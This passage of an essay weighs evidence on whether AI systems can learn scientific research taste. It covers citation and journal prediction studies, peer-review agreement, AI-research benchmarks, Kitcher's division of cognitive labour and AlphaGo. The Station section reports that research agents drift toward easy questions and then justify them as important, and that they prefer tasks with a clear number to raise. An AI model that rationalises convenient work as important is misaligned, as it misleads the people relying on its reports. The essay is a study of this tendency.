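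This is good evidence that a model can learn which papers other researchers will cite. It is less clear that this amounts to taste, because the model is asked which paper has more citations, and in a published example it lists "citation momentum" among its considerations. A researcher who chose problems by their likely citations would probably have a successful career, but would also be known for following fashion.

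Tong and colleagues also used the trained judge to teach a second model to propose research. Given a paper, this model suggests several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This reward is an objective function for proposing research, which the sceptics' second premise rules out. After training, the model's ideas had higher predicted impact than those from the untrained version. Their actual impact could not be compared, because unpublished ideas have no citations to count.

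*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) argues that citations are the wrong thing to learn from, because they build up over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are unavailable to anyone deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong and colleagues trained models on journals' decisions instead. Experts in eight social sciences sorted journals into four tiers. The researchers then reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing, and trained the models to predict the tier of the journal that had published it.

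Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best of the trained models in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The strongest general models, which had no such training, averaged about 32%. Training one of the small models cost about $10 per field.

These results are more relevant to choosing questions than the citation results are, because the pitches leave out methods and findings. But every pitch came from a published article, so the data exclude ideas that every journal rejected or that someone abandoned after a month. Researchers also often adjust their question once they know the answer. And because journals have their own fashions and hierarchies, journal tiers still reflect the research community's judgment, as citations do, but at an earlier stage.

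### How good are the human judges?

For management research, Gong and colleagues gave the same pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The editors' majority vote picked the right tier 41.6% of the time, against 59.2% for the best trained model. The comparison favours the model because it was trained on 4,479 labelled pitches. Each editor rated only eight, and a typical pitch had about three ratings, so the majority vote was often two against one. The comparison is still informative because these are the people who decide what the journals publish.

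Their result is in line with earlier research on peer review. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers' agreement had an average kappa of 0.17. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept half the papers, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. With a kappa of 0.17, they agree on 58.5%. Seniority and editorial experience do not make reviewers more consistent.

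Low agreement limits how accurate the reviewers can be. Suppose each paper has a right verdict, and each reviewer independently reaches it with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². This probability is 58.5% when *a* is about 71%. If the reviewers share some prejudices, *a* is lower.

So a sceptic should not compare machines with an ideal human judge. But refereeing other people's papers is a different task from choosing one's own problem. A scientist knows what her laboratory can do, may think about a problem for years, and can change her mind after a month of poor results. Poor agreement among referees is therefore weak evidence of how well the best scientists choose their problems.

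Anthropic found the same disagreement when it built a test of taste in AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score proposals written by a language model, and assigned four researchers to each proposal. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among preferences that a researcher was strongly confident about after the discussion, agreement with people outside the pair was 68%. Some of the disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

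The finished test has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to 50%. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the test cannot rank the models, and Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance.

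Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), another test of taste, guards against this by counting an answer only if it stays the same when the order is swapped. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

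Models may do worse on Anthropic's test than at predicting citations and journal tiers because of differences in training. The successful models had seen thousands of verdicts from the community whose judgements they were predicting, while the models on Anthropic's test had seen a few examples at most. Even on the journal test, strong general models without such training did little better than guessing. Another possible explanation is that topic and style are strong predictors of citations and journals, while judging a proposal on its merits is harder. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and a much larger set of expert comparisons would help to show how much each contributes.

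### One researcher's taste

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats some disagreement about ideas as a real difference between people, whereas a single score for each idea treats it all as noise around a common standard. The paper's system rates each proposal on six criteria (generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity) and learns how much weight a particular researcher gives to each.

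Suppose proposal A is 2 points better than proposal B on novelty and 2 points worse on generality. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 1 and generality a weight of 0.5 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and prefers A. If she swaps the weights, she gets 1 − 2 = −1 and prefers B. The system can also learn rules for cases that fixed weights get wrong.

The system starts from a general pattern of preferences and then adapts it to the individual. To improve the starting point, Fan and colleagues give a "teacher" model data on what later happened to each research direction. The teacher uses this data to identify a "student" model's mistakes and rewrite the student's scoring guide. The student then judges new proposals using the improved guide, without data on their later outcomes.

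Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each supplied 15 comparisons. Their preferences often differed sharply and were sometimes opposite for the same pair. Fan and colleagues report that their system could predict these opposing preferences. In a separate trial, its personalised rankings were better at bringing up proposals that users then chose to inspect, refine or pursue.

A weighted sum with a few extra rules, fitted to 15 choices, captured part of what interests a researcher, which sceptics often say is too personal for a formula. The sample was very small, with seven people in one field. The system learned preferences that each researcher had spent years acquiring, and these may not match what she ought to work on.

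### Models that propose research of their own

For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six models. They compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

The comparison covers five features of an idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A match on a rarely shared feature counts for more. A feature has a weight of 1 if half of the human papers share it with a similar paper, and a weight of 4 if only one in sixteen does. The human papers matched one another on only about 11 to 14% of the weighted total, so Zhong and colleagues use that as the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached 18% of the human level, and 26% of it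 on a similar measure of which earlier papers they cited. Using up to 17 times as many agents still left a large gap.

A proposal that matches no human paper might be a brilliant idea that everyone else missed, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest. These proposals trailed the human papers most in expected success and least in presentation.

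The machines' proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. This does not fit the sceptics' picture very well, because machines that were good at answering questions but bad at choosing them should miss mainly on the problem. The difference is partly because some of the agents were given a topic, and because a problem is easier to match in general terms than a plan. The six models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weaker evidence about the strongest systems.

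*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) compared AI models' judgement of which experiments were worth pursuing with the experiments' results. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing, working either alone or as a team. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Another AI agent then tried to carry out every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones.

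A panel of three AI auditors and two AI judges of novelty considered 194 of 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than taking the first experiment the model wrote down. About 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

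With only seven papers, a modest skill at ranking could easily have gone undetected, and the auditors were language models whose own ability to judge research is in doubt. The result still fits how companies use such systems. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of agents used inside four leading AI companies. The assessment found no evidence that any of the companies relied on these agents to set research agendas or budgets.

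A much more favourable result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments, but not how well they choose questions. *TasteVal* defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but its test fixes the problem in advance. A model decides which experiments to run on eight machine-learning tasks, and a separate AI agent writes the code. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best attempts by 24 human experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, which a researcher deciding what to study usually lacks.

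### What is left of the second premise

These studies mainly weaken one version of the second premise, the claim that no machine can learn from existing data an objective function for choosing what to pursue. Models trained on a community's past judgments can rank questions that were not in their training data, often well above chance, and in management research they did so better than editors by the journals' own standard. The studies don't refute the other version, that nobody can write the function down, because no one can read a formula for taste off a network's weights, but that version matters less if a network can learn taste without a formula.

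A model can predict which proposal a researcher will prefer without representing why she wants to know the answer, so successful prediction does not refute the claim that no function could express a scientist's goal.

The studies also provide very little evidence about breakthroughs. All the training signals come from what a community has already approved, and, as Thomas Wolf argues, the community may think a question that changes its field is foolish. A model trained on citations would have to depart from its training to rate the ignored paper in the table above highly. Someone could test whether a model can do this by training it only on papers published before, say, 1980, and asking it to pick out the neglected ones that later became important. None of these studies tried that, and until someone does, a sceptic can reasonably say that machines have learned only the taste of normal science.

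### Recommendations that steer research

Even if a model learned good taste, letting it help decide what scientists work on would raise four concerns for Khosrowi: whether anyone could tell that it was working, whose standards it applied, whether it could reach anything truly new, and how it handled values.

Systems that recommend research topics are hard to evaluate because their recommendations change the outcomes they predict. Suppose 100 research teams would have divided evenly between two topics. A trusted system predicts that the first topic will grow, and 30 teams move to it from the second. The first topic now has 80 teams, so the prediction has come true whether or not the topic merited the extra teams. Some teams might instead avoid the predicted topic because they expect too much competition.

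In a test on old papers, the system's predictions cannot affect how those papers turned out. Once scientists use the system to choose their research, its predictions may come true only because scientists acted on them. The system might be speeding up good work that people would have done anyway, or leading them to good work they would have missed. It might equally be leading them into poor work, or away from good work that it cannot recognise.

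Researchers could work on this difficulty by running an experiment in which some laboratories, chosen at random, receive recommendations and others do not. Khosrowi also calls for experiments and simulations. But the most important results might take decades to appear.

The concern about standards is that a topic may grow simply because it has money and well-connected researchers behind it. Khosrowi accuses developers of moving from "scientists will probably study this" to "scientists should study this" without an argument. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans built a system that can instead suggest hypotheses researchers are unlikely to think of by themselves, but an idea is not good just because it is unlikely to occur to anyone.

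Human reviewers have no independent standard either, and they work within the same system of funding and prestige. Khosrowi anticipates this objection and replies that automation spreads bias more widely and makes it more uniform. The prejudices of many different reviewers partly cancel out, but a few dominant systems could push a whole field in the same direction. I find this convincing, and the eight identical first choices in Kanke's study are a small example of such uniformity. Personalised systems like that of Fan and colleagues might help, but they risk giving researchers the answers they already want.

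Khosrowi suspects that systems trained on published work will combine familiar ideas well but seldom suggest a new way of thinking about a phenomenon. The evidence so far mostly supports him, since few of the experiments in Kanke's study opened a new direction and the proposals in *IdeaTaste* that matched no human paper were the weakest. However, models differ a great deal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, which suggests that the shortage of new ideas is not a fixed property of language models.

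The last concern is that whether a disease or a star deserves more research money depends partly on what people value. People could set the values and let a machine find the research that best serves them, but Khosrowi points out that scientists often discover what they value as they work. For example, research on AI systems raised worries about bias, which then changed the direction of that research. He also describes, without endorsing, the view that a discovery is significant only because people played the right part in deciding that it was. On that view, machines by definition cannot set the agenda, however good their judgement is.

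In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan (2025) makes a more practical version of the argument. Science has limited money and attention, and every choice about how to use them reflects somebody's priorities. Tan accepts that AI may become good at some of these choices, but argues that people must still make them because nobody can hold an AI system accountable.

This is a fairly good reason for keeping people in charge, but it does not show that a machine's judgement would be worse than theirs. A funding agency could let a model rank its applications and still be accountable for its funding decisions, as it is now when it follows the advice of a panel whose members show little agreement with one another.

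## Why researchers specialise, and whether machines do

Sceptics say specialisation is one of the things that let people make breakthroughs, but the word describes two habits with different causes. Researchers concentrate on one field because nobody lives long enough to learn them all. Some also persist with an unpopular line of work, as the geologist Alexander du Toit did with continental drift in the 1930s. A funding agency that ranks applications also influences how many people work on each topic, and even a sensible ranking can send too many of them to the same one. A machine might have no need to concentrate on one field yet still be unable to persist with an unpopular idea.

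### The burden of knowledge

Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, adds that newcomers must first learn what the giants knew, which takes longer as knowledge grows. Knowledge can't be handed over in a day, as a factory can, because each person is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. Later generations can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin, who knew how to turn their design into a working chip.

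Jones looked for this burden in US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors working alone became roughly 6% less likely per decade to change technical field between patents.

He also measured how much knowledge lay behind each patent, by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in areas with more prior knowledge worked in larger teams and changed fields less often. Surprisingly, they were hardly any older at their first patent, and the average age was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories.

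Jones's explanation starts from a formula for the cost of an education:

cost = (*b* × *D*)^ε

Here *D* is the depth of knowledge in an area, *b* is the breadth of what a person learns within it, and ε is a positive number that sets how fast the cost of learning rises. If *D* is twice as large for drugs as for toys, a drug inventor who learns half as broadly as a toy inventor has the same learning cost. People also avoid crowded areas, where they would duplicate one another's work and earn less, so expected incomes even out across areas. Studying much longer in one area than in another is then not worthwhile, so inventors in deep areas narrow their expertise instead.

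Most patents are not breakthroughs, and the inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample. But his account is hard to reconcile with the view that narrow expertise is a source of discovery. In his model, a broader education makes an inventor more productive, and people specialise only because that education would take too much study.

### Does a machine that has read every field need to specialise?

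Training a large language model is very expensive, but its developers pay for it once and can then copy the weights. Each copy starts with everything the original learned, while a professor's students start near the beginning. This mostly removes the main reason for specialisation in Jones's model. A system that knows both immunology and materials science might also find connections between them that few people could find.

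Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, regard searching through an enormous number of combinations as the central difficulty of frontier science, and they expect AI to help. They represent a team's productivity as the product of four factors: how well it generates questions, ideas and designs, and how well it tests them. If AI tripled the last three factors without changing the first, productivity would rise 27-fold. If the questions also became a tenth as good, most of that gain would be lost. They think human judgement will remain indispensable at some stages for perhaps ten years, but their model assumes this and does not derive it.

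Expertise also takes more than reading. A good experimenter knows how a particular instrument tends to go wrong, even if nobody has written it down. A system working beyond the published literature has to learn from its own experiments, which takes time and money however much it has read.

Copies of one model will also often agree about what to try next, because they were all trained on the same data. Ten people trained in ten laboratories would disagree, and losing that disagreement can harm a research community more than one might expect.

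### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance of success, so every chemist uses X-rays, and they have still not found the structure.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between method A and method B. If *n* of them use A, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and if *n* of them use B, it succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first researcher on A therefore has a 40% chance of success, the second adds 20 percentage points, the third adds 10, and so on towards a limit of 80%. The figures for B are half as large. Kitcher uses curves of this shape.

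With all ten on A, the chance of success is about 80%. With seven on A and three on B, A succeeds with probability 0.794 and B with probability 0.35. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.794)(1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.87.

The last three people were adding almost nothing to A, so moving them to the worse method helps.

Each of the ten researchers may still prefer A. Someone who only wants to be using the method that finds the answer will compare A's 80% chance of success with B's 35% and leave B. If everyone reasons this way, all ten end up on A, even though nobody has misjudged the odds.

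Kitcher then imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, so each chemist's chance is the method's probability of success divided by the number of chemists using it.

| People on A and B | At least one method succeeds | Chance of the prize for each person on A | Chance of the prize for each person on B |
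|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 79.9% | 8.0% | none there |
| 9 and 1 | 83.9% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 85.8% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 86.6% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| 6 and 4 | 86.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

When all ten researchers are on A, the first to leave raises their chance of winning the prize from 8% to 20%. A second and a third also gain by leaving. A fourth would see their chance fall from 11.3% to 9.4%, so seven stay on A and three work elsewhere, which is close to the best possible split. The researchers spread out better when they are motivated by greed than they did when they were motivated by concern for the truth.

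Like Kitcher's model, the table leaves out the case where both methods succeed and two groups claim one prize. If a coin toss decides who was first in that case, the same reasoning leads to eight on A and two on B. The community's chance is then about 86%, still well above 80%.

Scientists compete to be first to make a discovery. The first gets the credit, and a rival who was days behind gets none. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this apparently unfair custom distributes researchers among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Rewarding scientists for effort alone would give them no reason to leave a crowded method.

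The device doesn't always work. Suppose method B needs a team, so that one person working on it has only a 6% chance of success, while two have a 20% chance between them, three have 34% and four have 40%. Nobody will leave method A on their own, because they have an 8% chance if they stay. If two people leave together, each has a 10% chance, and a third then gains by following them. Kitcher suggests that one advantage of laboratory directors is that they can take their students with them when they change their minds. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good distribution depends on institutions as well as on self-interest.

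### What the prize can and cannot replace

A reward can therefore produce this kind of specialisation. The selfish chemists on method B have no special interest in it and would leave if the odds changed, yet they do work the community needs someone to do. Since the reward is itself a very short objective function, this counts against the sceptics' second premise, that no objective function can capture a choice based on interest and specialisation.

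However, the reward depends on how many other people in the community have chosen each method, which nobody could learn by studying the methods themselves. It also depends on other people's agreement about what counts as an answer. A machine that scored each method purely on its merits would assign every copy of itself to A. Its developers could prevent this by giving the copies the prize rule, or by assigning seven to A and three to B. Kitcher illustrates the problem with a philosopher-monarch who commands all the scientists in a country. A company running a thousand agents is in much the same position.

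The monarch still has to know roughly how promising each method is. In the example, the first person to try B has half of B's full chance of success. If the researchers believe that B's chance could never exceed 16%, however many people worked on it, the first person to switch would expect less than the 8% available on A, so nobody switches. If they are wrong and B's maximum is really 40%, competing for the prize still keeps everyone on A, but one stubborn person who tried B anyway would raise the community's chance of success from 80% to 84%.

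Continental drift looked unpromising in the 1920s and 1930s because apparently rigorous calculations showed that the forces needed to move continents would be impossibly large. Du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if they were being unreasonable. He says much the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Priestley was wrong, and stubbornness is no guide to which neglected ideas are good, but it can keep some good ideas alive when everyone underestimates their chances.

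This seems to be the best argument that a prize cannot replace interest, though it doesn't require anything mysterious. A developer could make some agents persistent by forbidding them to change direction, and one research group has done almost exactly that.

### What AI agents do when left to choose

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports an experiment with Station, an environment where six AI agents form a small research community. Three ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own directions, ask a coding assistant to run experiments, write to one another and submit papers to a reviewing agent. A run lasts 300 rounds, without internet access or human intervention, and the agents receive no score for their progress.

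Agents in this position tend to drift towards easy questions and then justify them as important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys where the light is best. They added two mechanisms to counter it. The first makes one agent a Supervisor, which cannot run experiments or suggest topics. It requires every other agent to propose a direction and keep to it for at least 60 rounds, and it is instructed to refuse almost all requests to change early. The second, Meta Reflection, makes each agent review its work every 50 rounds as an outside expert would, using one of eleven prompts chosen at random.

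One of those prompts has the agent consider whether it has a distinct research taste or just follows trends, such as what the other agents are doing. The agent then has to think about leaders in the field and the convictions that guided them, adopt the taste that suits it best, and write a policy for keeping that taste after the next failed experiment. The prompt's example is Geoffrey Hinton, who thought AI should learn from the brain and worked on deep learning for years before it was widely recognised.

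This is close to an instruction to be du Toit. Du and Chung did not test the prompt separately, so there is no way to tell whether it gave any agent a lasting taste. GPT-5.5 also wrote all the reflections, whichever model normally ran the agent, so tastes that were meant to be distinct all came from one model.

To test Station as a whole, Du and Chung gave its agents the main questions from three recent papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for oral presentation, but withheld the results. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. They gave two other automated research systems at least as much time for experiments as Station.

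| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing program form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Enforced commitment explains only part of these differences. When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, recovery on the question about plans fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still about three times the best result from the other systems. Agents stayed with a direction for an average of 55.5 rounds instead of 67. The biggest loss was in findings that required an agent to build on its own earlier results, as one would expect if persistence matters. But the comparison covers only three runs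 on one question, and it cannot separate the effect of the Supervisor from that of the reflections.

Station had also recovered 61.2% of the findings by round 100, so the remaining 200 rounds added almost nothing on average. Human specialisation often produces results late, but Station showed little sign of this.

The agents' own choices were less impressive than their rediscoveries. For the paper on plans, an author rated 24 of their proposals that did not overlap with its findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or a 2 out of 5. The author complained that the proposals concentrated on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. On the question about time, agents often worked on improving a network's memory instead of explaining how it remembered and forgot. The agents had no objective function to follow, and Du and Chung think improving memory was easier partly because it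 gave them a clear number to raise.

One expert's ratings are limited evidence, and rediscovery tests reward agents for sharing the interests of the people whose paper they reconstruct. The models may also have seen some of the findings in training, since the paper on plans appeared in April 2025 and the models' knowledge cutoffs ranged from January 2025 to January 2026.

Two further runs had no paper to match. One was on subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a preference, such as liking cats, to another model through training data made up only of numbers. The agents found that this could fail when training adjusted every layer of the receiving network, and that training only the early layers fixed it. In follow-up tests, the share of answers naming cats was about 6% before training, 4% after training every layer and 30% after training only the early ones. The result also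 held for four other animals, and Du and Chung believe it is new. It is a real but modest discovery, which the agents made by following up an earlier result, although people had chosen the subject.

Station shows that a rule can produce something that works like commitment. An agent held to its topic by a Supervisor may not be committed to anything, but some doctoral students would also give up early without supervisors and three-year grants. A stronger objection is that the rule keeps agents on whatever they proposed, and most of the proposals the expert rated were poor. Du Toit, by contrast, persisted with a theory that turned out to be largely right.

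### When everyone chooses the same topics

If AI systems do more of the choosing, the variety of their choices matters as well as the quality. In the example with ten researchers, each extra person on A helps by trying something the others have not. Ten copies of a model that all made the same attempt would have only one person's chance of success, 40% instead of 80%. Real models vary their answers somewhat, so their chance would fall between the two. However, the identical first choices in Kanke's study and the gap that extra agents did not close in *IdeaTaste* suggest that more copies add limited variety. Station's mixture of three companies' models may have added variety, but Du and Chung did not test it against a community running on one model.

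There is much more data on what happens when human scientists use AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers reported research that relied on AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

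People chose these topics, and Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six natural sciences. Most of the evidence therefore concerns older kinds of AI, and we can learn little from it about the taste of language models. The comparison between scientists may also overstate what AI did for them, since ambitious researchers in well-funded laboratories probably adopt new tools first. The fall in the range of topics is also small, at under 5%. It would be more worrying if the missing topics were the unusual ones, which is plausible because AI tools work best where there is already plenty of data.

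This pattern complicates Kitcher's argument. His selfish chemists spread out because each newcomer to a method reduces everyone else's chance of the prize. Citations probably have the opposite effect, since a popular topic has more people writing papers that can cite yours. James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, leads a group that blames local incentives for pushing scientists to "optimize what's already known", according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. Whether self-interest produces variety therefore depends on the reward, and an AI system trained to seek citations would have the same incentive to work on popular topics.

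One remedy could be the system that Evans built with Jamshid Sourati to suggest hypotheses that people are unlikely to think of. It uses the published literature to model how subjects are connected and which scientists know about them. Some links, say between a material and a useful property, look scientifically plausible and lie close to many people's expertise, so somebody will probably find them soon. The system can favour links that look just as plausible but are likely to be missed because hardly anyone knows enough about both subjects.

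This reverses specialisation, because the machine looks for the gaps between human specialists. It also differs from novelty search, because it looks for ideas that are plausible as well as new. That matters because Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best way to search. But the machine has to judge plausibility from what people have already written. Geologists in 1930 had considered continental drift and mostly rejected it, so it was not an overlooked connection. A system that learned what was plausible from their papers would have had good reason to reject it too.

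## What game-playing systems show

Unlike a system that learns from geologists' papers, a Go program need not inherit experts' mistakes, because the result of a game can show that the experts were wrong. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Strong players rely on judgement they can't fully put into words, and sceptics describe a scientist's sense of what to work on in the same way.

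### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that first beat a professional player.

The policy network proposes moves by giving each legal move a probability. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what strong human players did next, and it was right 57% of the time on new positions. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

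The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game the improved copy had played against itself. When the team trained it on every position from complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

The search plays out possible continuations and decides which to examine next. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

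*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have used the move, on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is how often the search has tried it, *T* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. (This is the form used in a later version, which is almost identical.)

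Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 89 times, with an average result of 0.30 and a probability of 0.5, so A scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 10/90 ≈ 0.36. It has tried move B 11 times, with an average result of 0.25 and a probability of 0.2, so B scores 0.25 + 0.2 × 10/12 ≈ 0.42. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average result so far.

When a simulation reaches a position that the search has not examined, AlphaGo averages two estimates of it, one from the value network and one from quickly playing the game to the end. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

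### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of its five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. For its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have chosen the third or fourth. Google put the chance that a human would play this move at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

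The figure of 1 in 10,000 is AlphaGo's own estimate, not a count from human games. It presumably came from the policy network, which was trained to imitate human players. If so, the formula shows how the program could play a move to which that network gave such a low probability. With *c* at 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.001 after 100 simulations, but 0.1 after a million. Once the search has tried the move, good results raise *Q*, and the low probability matters less and less.

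Move 37 was remarkable because it was both rare and good. Rarity alone is not impressive, since a beginner can easily find a move that no professional would play. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability and helped him win his only game of the match.

### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. Its results answer an objection a sceptic could raise about AlphaGo, that its judgement came from the people it had begun by imitating.

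AlphaGo Zero has one network, which both proposes moves and estimates who will win. In each position the search uses the network's proposals and usually arrives at better ones. Training then adjusts the network to lower a penalty with two main parts:

(*z* − *v*)² − (π₁ ln *p*₁ + π₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

The first part compares the network's forecast *v* with the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the player won, this part is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.01 for a forecast of 0.9. The second part is lowest when the network's move probabilities (*p*₁, *p*₂ and so on) match those from the search (π₁, π₂ and so on). A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

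After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was late to learn ladders, a type of capturing sequence that beginners learn almost immediately.

The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Predicting experts' moves is therefore a different skill from playing well, and training for the first can produce a weaker player. Models that learn research taste from citations and journal decisions could have the same problem, because they learn to predict experts' judgments and research has no equivalent of a game's result to show when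 those judgments are wrong.

AlphaGo Zero is the strongest case for originality in a machine. Its network learned from wins and losses alone to forecast who will win, and this forecast is a judgement of which positions are worth exploring. Nobody wrote down what makes a position promising. This counts against Poincaré's view that the rules for judging what is promising are too subtle for a machine to apply.

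But Silver and Schrittwieser's team gave AlphaGo Zero the legal moves, a perfect way to work out the position after any move, the board's shape and symmetries, and a method of scoring finished games, which defined winning. A chemist has no perfect simulator of chemistry, and can't repeat a career 4.9 million times, as AlphaGo Zero did with games of Go, to learn which early choices lead to a discovery.

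A position in Go is also worth exploring only as a means to winning. Much of a scientist's judgement is likewise about means, such as a mathematician's choice of which lemma to try on the way to a theorem. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can learn this sort of judgement when the final goal is fixed and easy to check. The system did not have to judge whether the goal itself was worth pursuing.

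### What Halina says AlphaGo lacks

In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Marta Halina (2021) judges AlphaGo by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. They look for two abilities behind insight, which are working through a solution mentally before acting and understanding general properties of objects, such as weight and rigidity, that apply far beyond the current problem. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a long string. Some ravens reach it on their first attempt by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and standing on it.

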